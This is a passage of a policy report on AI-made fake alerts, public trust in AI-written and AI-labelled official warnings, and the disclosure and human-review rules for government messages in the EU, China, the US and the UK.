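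These records are easily lost. Many platforms compress files on upload and strip out the attached data, and a screenshot is a new file without the original record. Beaty describes social media platforms' adoption of the standard as minimal. Forgers can also leave the record out, just as they can ignore a law requiring labels on AI-made content. The system's value therefore depends on what people can conclude from a missing record.

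Suppose that 90 of 100 official-looking notices are genuine, that the agency attaches a signed record to each of them, and that forgeries never have a valid record. If platforms preserve only 10 per cent of the records, 81 genuine notices and 10 forgeries appear without one, so a notice with no record is still 89 per cent likely to be genuine. If platforms preserve 99 per cent, only about one genuine notice lacks a record, compared with ten forgeries, and a notice with no record is only 8 per cent likely to be genuine. Signing notices therefore does little to expose forgeries until platforms keep and display the records.

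Provenance records could also make it easier to dismiss honest witnesses. A resident might film a failed pump on an old phone that doesn't create these records, and officials could use that as a reason to ignore the video. Agencies should sign their own messages, but they shouldn't assume that unsigned evidence from the public is false.

### Corrections and prepared rebuttals

Most corrections come too late. Baig and colleagues published their fact check on 30 July and Elmas on 31 July, while Full Fact's appeared on 29 August. Beaty cites research which found that the median half-life of engagement on viral posts can be under two hours. If engagement keeps halving at a steady rate, the share still to come after *t* hours, with a half-life of *h* hours, is

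2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a half-life of two hours, 71 per cent of the engagement is still to come after one hour, about 12 per cent after six hours and 0.02 per cent after a day. Late corrections have some use because people repost old fakes, as happened with the tsunami compilations.

Agencies can correct fakes faster than fact-checkers because they know which notices they have issued and which roads they have closed. Maui's police answered the rumour about Winfrey with "Oprah's road is open to get Upcountry." The rumour kept spreading, but the correction gave people the fact they needed to choose an escape route. Committed believers are harder to persuade, and a list of checked facts barely changed their minds in Costello and colleagues' experiment on the attempt to kill Donald Trump. Somebody who just wants to know whether a notice is real should be much easier to convince.

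Fact-checkers often identify AI-made videos by their mistakes, such as a car that changes colour or sunbathers who don't react to a wave. These mistakes will become rarer as models improve, so checking when an image was posted is a more lasting test. An account on X posted a picture of a flooded California neighbourhood, captioned "Balboa is gone", several hours before any wave was due. When agencies publish expected arrival times, people can easily reject pictures posted too early.

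Officials can also prepare a rebuttal before a fake appears, which is called prebunking. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) warned readers in September about a series of viral videos with alarming weather alerts for a single state. Beaty recommends prebunking before each hurricane, wildfire or flu season, and covering fabricated official warnings. An agency could draft its denial in advance, leaving blanks for the name of the forged notice and a link to the real one.

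Prebunking could also make people suspicious of true warnings, since many genuine alerts are alarming and cover a single state too. In an invented example, somebody sees 80 genuine warnings and 20 fakes. Before a prebunking campaign, they believe 12 of the fakes and doubt 4 of the genuine warnings. Afterwards, they believe only 6 fakes but doubt 12 genuine warnings. If the warnings concern floods, they are probably worse off. A campaign should therefore teach people where to check a warning, and researchers should test its effect on belief in true warnings as well as fakes.

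Beaty suggests that platforms stop paying people for fast-spreading, unverified posts during a crisis, and slow the spread of posts containing hazard keywords in the affected area. Ending the payments would have removed much of the motive for the Shaoxing video without silencing anyone. Slowing posts by keyword is riskier, because a call for rescue may also contain the word "flood". Both measures need the platforms' cooperation, but Bittle (2026) reports in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* that major social media companies have given up on fact-checking and moderation.

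### Anti-rumour powers and Li Wenliang

Chinese authorities also rely on punishment. Four days after the Yichang story, the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against false information from independent accounts. In 2025, people who spread rumours and deliberately disrupted public order could face up to 10 days' detention, according to Sixth Tone. Fabricating or knowingly spreading false reports of disasters or epidemics could bring up to seven years in prison. There is a reasonable case for punishing someone who invents a shipwreck and causes rescuers to search for it.

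The same powers can silence people who are right. On 30 December 2019, after seeing a patient's test result, Wuhan eye doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat group that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from a local seafood market. SARS had killed hundreds of people in 2002 and 2003. On 1 January 2020 Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak. Two days later they made Li sign a reprimand for making false statements. He caught COVID-19 and died on 7 February. In March, after a national investigation found the reprimand improper, the police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

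Li's message was partly wrong, because the disease was a new one caused by a virus closely related to the SARS virus, not SARS itself. An officer who considered only the statement's literal truth could therefore call it false. But the message correctly warned that a dangerous infection was spreading and that doctors should protect themselves. In late January 2020, an article on the social media account of China's Supreme People's Court suggested that the public might have been better off believing the rumour, because people might have started wearing masks.

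Early reports of real emergencies often contain errors like Li's, because the people who notice a danger first rarely have complete information. AI-made fakes could make officials even less willing to listen to such reports, since each proven fake makes the next alarming report easier to dismiss.

It is better to ask whether someone knew a report was false than whether every detail was accurate. A person who asks a model for a video of a burning factory knows there is no fire, while Li had evidence and believed what he wrote. Chinese police do not always seem to make this distinction. Sixth Tone reports that they detained three people over a false death rate for people born in the 1980s and warned six others who passed it on, although the state broadcaster thought the figure had probably come from an AI's calculation error.

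It also matters who decides what is false. The regulator has publicised another story as an AI-made rumour. In that story, officials threatened a 65-year-old fruit vendor with a fine of more than 1.4 million yuan. Local internet authorities and police found no record of the case. They may well be right, but officials were judging a story that had caused public anger at officials.

In Wuhan, health officials could have asked Li for the test result and told other hospitals what they had and hadn't confirmed. If he had been wrong, some doctors would have worn masks unnecessarily for a few days.

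## Do people trust official messages written by AI, and does disclosure change that?

People often rate AI-written official messages at least as highly as those written by human officials when they don't know that AI wrote them. They usually trust a message somewhat less when the agency tells them that AI wrote it, and they trust the agency much less if they learn that it hid this. These findings come mostly from surveys, which can't show whether lower trust would make people slower to leave a flooded street.

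### The words without a label

Studies of trust in AI-written messages often mix the effect of the words with the effect of knowing who wrote them. *LLM or Human?*, a 2026 paper on research summaries, reviews experiments that separate the two. In these experiments, people usually prefer AI-written answers when the source is hidden, but the preference shrinks once they learn that AI wrote them. The same pattern appears with adverts.

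*Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens* (Zhang and Nie, 2026) reports a Chinese experiment in which 220 citizens rated officials' replies without knowing that AI had reworded some of them. The replies came from 20 real exchanges on a national website where people write to local officials, with four exchanges each for service requests, policy questions, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. GPT-4o reworded the messages on both sides, making the officials' replies clearer, politer and more sympathetic. The table shows the average ratings for emergencies, out of 5.

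| Citizens' rating of the reply | Original | Reworded by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the content | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Politeness | 3.78 | 4.28 |
| Feeling heard | 3.45 | 3.73 |
| Empathy | 3.48 | 3.92 |

Across all five kinds of exchange, the rewording raised trust in the government by about 0.27 points, but clarity by only 0.10. People seem to have responded mainly to the tone of the replies. This is good for an agency whose staff write coldly when they are tired, but it also means an agency can gain trust without fixing problems any sooner.

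The other half of the experiment concerned messages to the government. GPT-4o softened citizens' angry or accusing language, and 214 civil servants rated the results. They found the reworded messages much politer, and the politeness score in emergencies rose from 3.33 to 4.15. Perceived urgency did not fall significantly overall or in emergencies, although Zhang and Nie had expected the softer language to hide how urgent a problem was. Requests and policy questions did seem slightly less urgent after rewording.

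This is encouraging for agencies that want to tidy up calls for help, but four emergency exchanges are too few to rule out the danger. Nearly three-quarters of the citizens were aged 18 to 35, and 92 per cent lived in cities. A reply to somebody who has written in is also different from a warning to people who may not know anything is wrong.

### Why feeling safe may be the wrong goal

Researchers in Texas tested messages that were closer to warnings. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, published by the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025, describes the project, which the city of Austin funded. In February 2025, when a sudden freeze was likely, the team ran AI-written and human-written Facebook adverts about emergency preparedness. The AI-written adverts made viewers more concerned, while the human-written ones made them feel safer. People also often found the AI-written adverts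 more credible.

Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare. The feeling of safety is therefore not necessarily a point in favour of the human writers. A warning should make people in danger realise it, and they should feel safer only once they have acted. An agency that chose drafts by how safe they made residents feel would favour the kind of false reassurance that Fadurudeen found in chatbots.

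Concern alone isn't enough either, because a frightened person who doesn't know which road is open may do nothing or something dangerous. The usual questions in warning research, such as whether readers feel the danger applies to them, are a better test of a draft.

The Texas result is hard to interpret further because the article includes no figures for concern or credibility, or information on whether the adverts carried an AI label. The team tracked clicks, comments and likes, which are better evidence of attention than of feelings. If the adverts had no label, the results show how people responded to the AI's writing, not whether they trust AI.

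### The cost of telling people

In most experiments on disclosure, telling people that AI was used lowers their trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 such experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves.

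In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to what people expect of human work. Using AI seems a less typical way to do the job, so the person seems less committed to it and the result seems less like their own judgement. If this is right, the penalty should vary with the kind of message. Few people expect a flood alert to express its writer's character, and agencies already write alerts from templates. Disclosure would probably reduce trust much more in a letter of condolence to families after a factory explosion.

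The most useful experiment for public agencies used real health messages. Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 US adults four social media posts from the CDC, the national public health agency, about melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what the researchers told them about AI. Each participant was in one of five groups, which saw:

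- the posts with no mention of AI
- the posts with a statement that AI had not been involved
- the posts with the label "This message was edited by AI"
- the posts with the label "This message was generated by AI"
- the posts with no mention of AI, followed by a note that news reports had found the CDC using AI for such posts and choosing not to disclose it

The two labels lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or about 3 per cent of the average score of 6.12. This drop is far smaller than those in Schilke and Reimann's examples. An agency's established reputation may keep its messages credible, or people may mind AI less when it makes a health poster than when it grades their essays.

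Denying the use of AI did not make posts significantly more credible than saying nothing. Readers apparently assumed that professional-looking posts were made by people, so an agency that doesn't use AI has little to gain from saying so, at least until suspicion becomes more common.

The labels also made people learn less. Participants answered two questions about each post, and Long and colleagues write that those who saw an AI label knew 17 per cent less of the content. This seems to overstate the loss, because the figure matches the fall in the odds of a correct answer, which their statistical model estimates. The average participant got 6.32 of the 8 questions right, or 79 per cent, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1. Reducing those odds by 17 per cent gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76 per cent correct, a loss of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight.

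Even a loss this small could matter if someone forgets the name of the road to avoid. Distraction by the badge doesn't seem to explain the loss, because people who saw a similar badge saying AI was not used learned as much as those who saw no badge.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found a limited penalty for AI labels. The experiment tested them on an article about a major policy proposal, using a representative sample of UK adults. The label made the article seem less accurate but had little other effect. The researchers found no significant difference between an article that argued for the policy and one that gave both sides, so a balanced tone may not protect an agency from the penalty.

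### Does "reviewed by an official" help?

An agency that discloses its use of AI might hope to avoid losing trust by adding that a responsible person checked the message. Schilke and Reimann tested this, as well as a statement that AI had only proofread the work, and trust still fell in every case. Long and colleagues found that "edited by AI" was no better than "generated by AI", and if anything slightly worse.

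More detailed disclosure may not help either. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI, or a detailed notice. The detailed notice listed the steps in which AI was used, said that human editors had overseen the work, and gave a contact for reporting errors. Only the detailed notice lowered readers' trust ratings, although about two-thirds of readers said they preferred detailed notices. The experiment was small, and the notice combined several pieces of information, so it can't show that the mention of human editors lowered trust.

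Other evidence is more favourable. Long and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that most people take an AI label to mean that a machine did everything. When they explained that AI had played only a limited part, such as improving clarity, the penalty disappeared. This explanation was much fuller than the word "edited", which may be why it worked.

The most favourable result comes from research on crisis messages. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes surveys of communication professionals and the public in the United States and Britain, supported by Penn State's Page Center. Clear disclosure increased the public's trust, especially when the message emphasised human oversight. In Britain, people who trusted AI more also trusted the organisation more, while in the United States they were more willing to pass the message on.

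Schilke and Reimann found the opposite. Both results could be right if Cheng's participants already knew or suspected that AI was involved, because a notice about human oversight would then reassure them. But Cheng's article includes no figures or description of what the team compared the disclosed messages with, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments that found a penalty. An agency shouldn't count on a short line about human review to preserve trust, though the review is still worth doing because it catches errors.

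Warnings also have very little room to explain how AI was used. Adding a space and "Written with AI and checked by staff." (37 characters) to the 337-character ammonia alert would bring it to 375 characters, 15 over the limit for a US phone alert. The agency would have to cut some of its safety advice. Where the law allows, it could instead explain its use of AI on its website and in preparedness campaigns, when people have time to read.

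### What happens when someone else reveals it

In Long and colleagues' experiment, hiding the use of AI damaged trust in the CDC much more than disclosing it at the start did. People who learned of the AI from the note at the end rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had seen a label from the start, and they also thought the agency was less transparent.

The paper is less clear about whether early disclosure harms trust in the agency. Long and colleagues report that disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but they also conclude that early disclosure did not harm the agency. Both can be true if 0.18 is the average across all three groups that learned of the AI, early or late. If those groups were equal in size, the early labels would have lowered trustworthiness very little and the late note by about half a point. However, the early labels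 didn't clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than saying nothing.

Other research supports the finding on concealment. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. In preliminary results from an experiment with 997 participants, *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) found no significant loss of credibility when the byline named AI, but a clear loss when readers learned of it later.

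Disclosing the use of AI may make people less likely to follow an agency's current warning, but hiding it may make them less likely to follow later ones if somebody finds out. Researchers have measured trust in both cases, but their experiments did not measure whether people followed warnings.

A simple calculation shows what an agency would need to know. Suppose that it sends *n* warnings and that disclosure means *d* fewer people act on each. If the agency hides its use of AI, there is a probability *q* that somebody exposes it, after which *c* fewer people act on each of the *m* remaining warnings. On average, hiding it costs more when

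*q* × *m* × *c* > *n* × *d*

For example, if an agency sent five flood warnings and disclosing the use of AI meant that 20 fewer people left each time, 100 fewer would leave in total. If the agency hid its use of AI and was exposed after the first flood, 60 fewer people might leave in each of the other four, or 240 in total. Hiding it would then lead to fewer people leaving, on average, than disclosing it if the chance of exposure were above 42 per cent. If exposure meant that only 30 fewer people left per flood, the chance would have to be above 83 per cent. These numbers are invented and nobody yet has real ones, so the trust experiments alone can't show which policy gets more people to safety.

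An agency that doesn't disclose its use of AI could realistically be found out. Bittle reports that hundreds of companies are marketing AI tools to emergency managers, and suppliers, colleagues or journalists could reveal that an agency uses one. A mistake could also reveal it, as happened with the inaccurate graphic of Hurricane Isaias, and people would then learn about the AI and the error at the same time.

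The experiment may exaggerate the damage in some cases, because participants read in the note that the CDC had decided not to disclose its use of AI. People might be more forgiving of an official who used a chatbot to shorten a sentence and didn't think to mention it. Participants also rated the CDC within minutes of reading the note, and their anger may fade before the next hurricane season.

Long and colleagues suggest that health agencies could avoid the dilemma by using AI for public messages only when its benefits make up for the penalty. Agencies can more easily do without AI for a poster about hearing loss than for an urgent warning in a language that nobody on duty can write.

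### When the message is wrong

Mistakes may damage trust in an agency more if AI made them. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications*, a 2025 review, reports that even minor factual errors in AI-generated health content can severely damage trust in both the AI and the institution that endorses the content. This doesn't show that people would forgive a human official for the same error.

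At a conference in July 2025, researchers presented an experiment comparing responses to emergency alerts from AI and from a person. In it, 420 people from a densely populated, disaster-prone community see a social media post telling them to evacuate before a hurricane. The post names either AI or a person as its source, and gives either the correct shelter or an address and route that local people would easily recognise as wrong. The researchers then ask how credible the alert is, how people feel, and whether they would follow or share it. They expected people to find AI alerts less credible and to judge AI errors more harshly, but the conference abstract reports no results.

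People are right to distrust an alert that gives the wrong shelter address, but their distrust does harm if they also ignore the next alert, which may be correct. A good follow-up study would send everyone a second, accurate warning and compare how many believe it.

People may also receive conflicting warnings from officials and an AI system. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI ones, and trusted them even more when the two agreed. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow whichever warned of the greater danger, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

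In those experiments, AI was a separate source of warnings and did not draft the government's, so the results mostly concern chatbots. They are mildly reassuring about errors such as Grok's claim that the tsunami warning for Hawaii had ended, because people who saw both that claim and the official warning would probably stay away from the coast. This does not apply to people who asked only Grok, since they would not see that the two sources disagreed.

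*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than negative ones. If the same is true in emergencies, labelling a message as AI-written might reduce trust in an all-clear more than in an evacuation order. The research wasn't about warnings, so this is only a guess.

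### From surveys to real danger

Most of this evidence comes from paid participants who were not in danger. Long and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes topics, and they acknowledge that more serious ones might produce different results. A label's effect in a real flood could be smaller or larger than in their experiment.

The effect of disclosure could be smaller in a real emergency because people have much stronger evidence of the danger. They can see the water rising, hear sirens and watch their neighbours pack. An alert that sets off every phone in the street also has more authority than a post in an online survey. Many people may never notice a line about AI at the end.

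It could be larger because leaving home is expensive and unpleasant, so even a small doubt may make somebody wait. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, both the short and the detailed notices made readers check sources more often, even though the short one didn't lower their ratings of trust. Checking helps protect people from forged notices, but it also delays those who need to leave. Long and colleagues found no such change in clicks on a link to more information, but people rarely clicked at all, averaging 0.31 clicks out of a possible four.

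Surveys can also miss the people whose reactions matter most. The Texas team had trouble recruiting from communities that distrust institutions, although it did reach speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean. Residents who distrust the city might care little whether AI or an official wrote a message, or they might take an AI label as proof that city officials didn't think them worth writing to.

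Agencies could test the effect of disclosure without experimenting on people in danger. Before the flood season, a city could send residents accurate messages asking them to sign up for alerts or collect free sandbags, and randomly vary whether each message mentions AI and human review. Comparing sign-ups and sandbags collected would show whether disclosure changes what people do when the task takes some effort. The city could then tell everyone about the test and see how many respond to its next message.

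## What must governments disclose, and who has to check the message?

The law sometimes requires agencies to disclose their use of AI. European Union law requires a label on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a competent person has checked it. Chinese rules require a label on AI-written posts even if a person has checked them. The British government promises human oversight but mostly lets its communicators decide when to label. American federal law has few rules on AI-written text, and the main relevant one concerns whether people know that a message comes from the government.

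Governments have separate duties to disclose that they used AI and that they are the source of a message. A county could put its name on a flood warning without saying that an AI model drafted it, and a ministry could label a post as AI-generated but attribute it to an invented resident.

To compare the rules, suppose a river is rising and a model drafts an evacuation notice from the incident log. A duty officer reads the draft, approves it after two minutes, and sends it to phones and social media.

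### The European Union: label it or review it

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations, including public authorities, to disclose that they used AI to write a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a weather institute's AI-generated storm warning on social media as an example. The label must be visible when readers first see the text, so a line in the terms of use isn't enough.

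An agency can leave out the label if somebody has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission's examples include a public safety warning that an official approves before the civil protection agency sends it. The duty officer's notice therefore looks exempt.

However, the approval has to be a real review, which the Commission defines as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" don't count. The guidelines set no minimum time, so whether two minutes is enough depends on what the officer did in that time.

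Article 50 doesn't require anyone to check the notice. An agency can comply by publishing an unread evacuation order with an AI label, although other laws or its own procedures may forbid this. This is a strange result for a warning, because the label doesn't help a family sent to the wrong shelter. The exception for reviewed text gives agencies a reason to review their drafts, but also to call a quick glance a review, since a label takes up scarce characters and usually reduces trust somewhat.

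The exception ends if AI changes the substance of the text after the review. If the officer approves a notice in English and a model then translates it into Greek and Bulgarian, the agency must either label each translation or have someone check it. This is sensible because a native speaker rejected many of the Bulgarian warnings in the CrisiLangs tests. An agency must also label or review any warning it drafted with AI before August 2026 if it publishes the warning now, which matters for agencies that prepare messages months ahead.

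This exception doesn't apply to images or video. If an agency posts a realistic AI-made video of a flooded high street that people could take for real footage, it must label the video, however carefully officials have checked it. A chatbot answer that only one person sees isn't published text, but under a separate rule the chatbot's developer must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

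The exception for law enforcement is harder to defend. The guidelines give the example of an AI-generated police warning of a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review. Article 50 requires no label if the law authorises this use of AI to prevent or investigate crime. It also doesn't require anyone to check the warning, even though a false one could cause a stampede.

An amending law of July 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus package, did not postpone the labelling duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for the machine-readable marks that developers must add to their systems' output. Developers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add them.

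Article 50 does not directly require a government to name itself, but the Commission says that agencies using the review exception should publish the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible for the text. A ministry posing as a local resident would therefore struggle to claim the exception, though it could apparently still comply with Article 50 by labelling the post as AI-generated.

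### China: a label even after review

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* gives the full text and mentions an AI-made picture of a child under rubble that spread after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025. The measures require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the company that provided the AI service. For text, the visible label may go at the beginning, at the end, at a suitable point in the middle or beside the text.

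Platforms must look for these labels and add their own notice that a post is, may be, or is suspected to be AI-generated, depending on the evidence. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must also declare it. Users can ask an AI company for text without a visible label, but they must then label it themselves, and the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

The measures contain no exception for human review or for emergencies, and no clause on government bodies. A duty officer who drafted the notice with a commercial chatbot and posted it on Weibo would apparently have to declare the use of AI, even after checking the text for an hour. It is less clear whether this applies to a phone alert, or to a model that the agency runs itself, because the measures are aimed at online services.

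The October 2025 guidelines for government models fill part of this gap. In them, the Cyberspace Administration of China tells departments to label model output and warn users about the models' limitations. It also calls for strict review of public services, and lists manual review, automatic risk controls and checks by several models as suitable measures. A department might therefore rely on a second model to check the first, which the European Commission would not accept as human review.

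China has the clearest rule on naming the source of a warning. Under Article 64 of the Emergency Response Law, an alert must state the type and level of danger, when it starts, the area at risk, what to do, and who issued the alert and when. Warning researchers recommend a similar list. Wei's comparison of the drafts shows that legislators added these requirements in 2023. The requirements apply to natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies, but not to public security incidents, so Article 64 doesn't require officials to state who issued a message about a protest.

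The law also requires governments to release information about emergencies promptly but sets no deadline. *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024), a China Daily summary on the legislature's website, mentions a ban on concealing information. That ban, in Article 61, covers only reports that officials and others pass to the authorities. A county could tell the province about a leaking dam within minutes, as Article 61 requires, and still be slow to tell residents. Other articles give residents some protection by allowing superiors to discipline officials who cause harm by failing to issue an alert in time or by publishing false information.

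Both drafts had an article on keeping emergency information confidential if it is a state or work secret. The final law leaves out that article, but China's secrecy law still applies.

The rule on false information also changed. The 2021 draft banned people from fabricating or spreading it, while the 2023 draft and the final law ban them from fabricating or *deliberately* spreading it. This wording should protect someone like Li Wenliang, who believed what he told his colleagues. But the authorities still decide what a person knew, and the police can use other laws against them.

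Journalists were more worried about Article 8, on the news media. *Revised Chinese law sparks concerns over tighter news reporting controls during emergencies* (Aw, 2024) quotes it as telling local governments to guide news organisations and support them in "reporting and control of discussions". The last phrase is a misleading translation of *yulun jiandu*, which normally means scrutiny of officials by the media and the public. China Daily translates it as "public oversight". The word "guide" is more worrying, because it translates *yindao*, the same word used in the Chinese term for public opinion guidance.

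Reporters told Aw they feared that officials would use the clause to promote the official account and keep them away from survivors. The State Council's information office replied that they had misunderstood a law meant to protect their right to conduct interviews. One reporter at a state broadcaster welcomed the changes. Recent experience supports the reporters' fears. In March 2024 officials in Hebei province pushed away state television reporters who were covering a deadly gas explosion. The city apologised after a rare rebuke from the official journalists' association, but a reporter from a less powerful outlet would be unlikely to get the same support.

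Another journalist said that police had asked him to leave Suzhou while he was reporting on a fatal stabbing. He expects this to continue, because the authorities can argue that such events aren't emergencies, so the law's promises to the media don't apply. Officials could thus use a narrow definition of an emergency to avoid duties while still relying on the broad one to claim powers.

### The United States: who is behind the message?

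No general federal rule seems to require American agencies to disclose that AI wrote a public message. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for guidance on labelling official content, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A memo from the White House budget office in April 2025 requires human oversight and other safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. A model that chose which streets to evacuate would probably count as high-impact, but one that only worded the officials' decision probably wouldn't.

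Some states have their own rules. Under a 2024 California law, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human employee. The law may not cover evacuation notices, which aren't obviously about a service or benefit and in California usually come from local law enforcement rather than a state agency.

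The rule on hidden sources is much older. Since 1951, annual spending laws have banned agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress hasn't authorised. Congress never defined the phrase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applies it to self-promotion by agencies, purely partisan material and covert propaganda. GAO considers material covert propaganda if an agency hides from the audience its role in producing it.

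In 2004 GAO applied this test to ready-made television stories about Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The health department's narrator had signed off like a reporter. The television stations knew where the stories came from, but viewers didn't, so GAO found a violation.

A 2015 case is closer to what generative models make possible. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a message supporting its clean water policy, and 980 people let a web service post it from their accounts, where it could reach about 1.8 million people. Readers could not tell from the post that the agency had written it, and GAO again found covert propaganda. The EPA used real supporters and a single text, but an agency could now have a model write 980 different posts for people who don't exist.

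The Justice Department disagreed with GAO about the television stories. In 2005 its Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies normally follow, argued that the ban doesn't cover purely factual material, even if the agency hides its role. By that reasoning, a federal agency could apparently post accurate evacuation routes under the names of invented residents, which GAO's interpretation would prohibit. Congress responded with a narrower rule that a ready-made news story must include a notice to the audience that a federal agency prepared or paid for it.

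The ban has two large gaps. It restricts federal spending, so it doesn't normally apply to a county that pays for its own messages. The government-wide version also covers only propaganda "within the United States", so it doesn't protect people abroad, such as the Filipinos whom the Pentagon misled about vaccines through fake accounts.

### The United Kingdom: a promise of oversight

Government Communications promises not to use generative AI to deliver messages to the public without human oversight. For fixed content such as press releases and posters, this means that the communicators who create the content and the person who leads the work both oversee its production and review. An evacuation notice seems to count as fixed content, so a duty officer who approved a draft alone might fall short of the policy, unless she held both roles.

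For chatbots, the oversight happens before launch, when staff configure and test the system. The policy doesn't require anyone to read each answer. A resident who asks an official chatbot about a road might therefore get an answer that nobody has checked, even though an official has reviewed the evacuation notice covering the same road.

The policy requires departments to tell people when they are using an AI-powered service. It also requires written consent before anyone makes an AI copy of a real person, such as a minister or a doctor, for a government message. The department must keep a public record of these cases and mention the AI in the content's description. For other uses, communicators will consider disclosure and declare AI "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". This is a poor test because it depends on what helps the campaign rather than on what the audience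 might want to know, and a department could follow it without ever labelling a warning.

The policy forbids misleading content, which should rule out posts by invented residents, but it has no specific rule on naming the government as the source. It applies to Government Communications and its suppliers, but doesn't clearly cover the police forces and local councils that would handle much of an evacuation.

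### What an officer can check in two minutes

The table applies the four systems to the evacuation notice.

| Question | EU | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency disclose AI? | Not if the officer checked the substance | Yes on social media, less clear for a phone alert | No general federal rule | No, it is mostly optional |
| Must it name itself? | Indirectly, if it uses the review exception | Yes, for a flood | Federal agencies may not hide their role | No specific rule in the AI policy |
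| Must a person check the text? | No, if the agency labels it | Review required in public services, but perhaps not by a person | No general federal rule | Yes |
| Main exception or gap | Police uses of AI | Source rule omits unrest | Propaganda ban omits most local spending | Policy may omit police and councils |

The officer's two-minute check matters most in the EU, where it determines whether the notice needs a label. Suppose the notice is 60 words long and contains five facts: the boundary of the area, the deadline, the safe road, the shelter address and a phone number. Reading it takes about 20 seconds. If comparing each fact with the incident log also takes 20 seconds, the whole check takes about two minutes. An officer who knows the district and has the log open could do a proper review in that time.

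Checking a web page with 600 words and 15 facts would take about eight minutes at similar speeds, so the same two minutes would be far too short. Two minutes would also be too short for the notice in three languages, even if the officer could read all three. The comparison can't reveal a mistake in the log itself, however long it takes.

An approval two minutes after the draft could follow either a careful review or a careless one. Agencies should therefore record which facts the officer checked and against what. If she made notes from the log before opening the draft, to guard against automation bias, those notes can also serve as evidence of the review. A box marked "I have reviewed this message" would be weak evidence, because she could tick it without reading anything.

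None of the AI labelling rules makes an agency liable just because its warning was wrong. An agency complies with Article 50 if an officer carefully reviews and approves an evacuation route, even if the route is mistaken, but not if it sends a correct route with neither a review nor a label. Residents need other rules to hold an agency responsible for bad advice. Chinese emergency law addresses this by allowing discipline for false official information that causes harm.

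### Who enforces the rules against the state?

In the EU, national regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible and the maximum is €750,000. Article 99 of the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own national and local authorities, so a civil protection agency that sends an unlabelled AI-generated notice nobody has checked might risk a fine in one country but not in another.

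Agencies can reduce their legal uncertainty by signing a voluntary code. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that independent experts wrote the code to set out practical steps for complying with Article 50. Regulators will check mainly whether agencies that sign follow it. Agencies that don't sign must show in another way that their reviews are adequate, and should expect more questions. The labelling duty is only four months old, so we don't yet know how willing regulators will be to investigate other parts of the state.

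In China, the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities both issued the labelling measures and enforce them. The internet regulator also co-wrote the guidelines for government models. The Emergency Response Law gives anyone the right to complain about officials who neglect their duties. The authorities must investigate, keep the complainant's identity confidential and tell them the result. The law's two drafts sent these complaints to higher-level governments, but the final text mentions only "relevant" ones.

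Higher levels of government can order a local government to correct its failures. This should work reasonably well when a county hides a flood from the province, but it helps residents much less if the province also wants the flood kept quiet. There is also no obvious authority to appeal to against the central leadership. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the national emergency plan of February 2025, the first new version in nearly 20 years according to a Peking University newsletter.

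GAO is more independent, because it works for Congress and publishes findings against the president's departments, though it can't fine them. An agency that breaks the spending ban is supposed to report this to Congress and the president, but the EPA rejected GAO's conclusion about its clean water message. GAO's decision also came more than a year after the message went out. Such a late decision might deter the next covert campaign, but it would come too late to help people during a flood.

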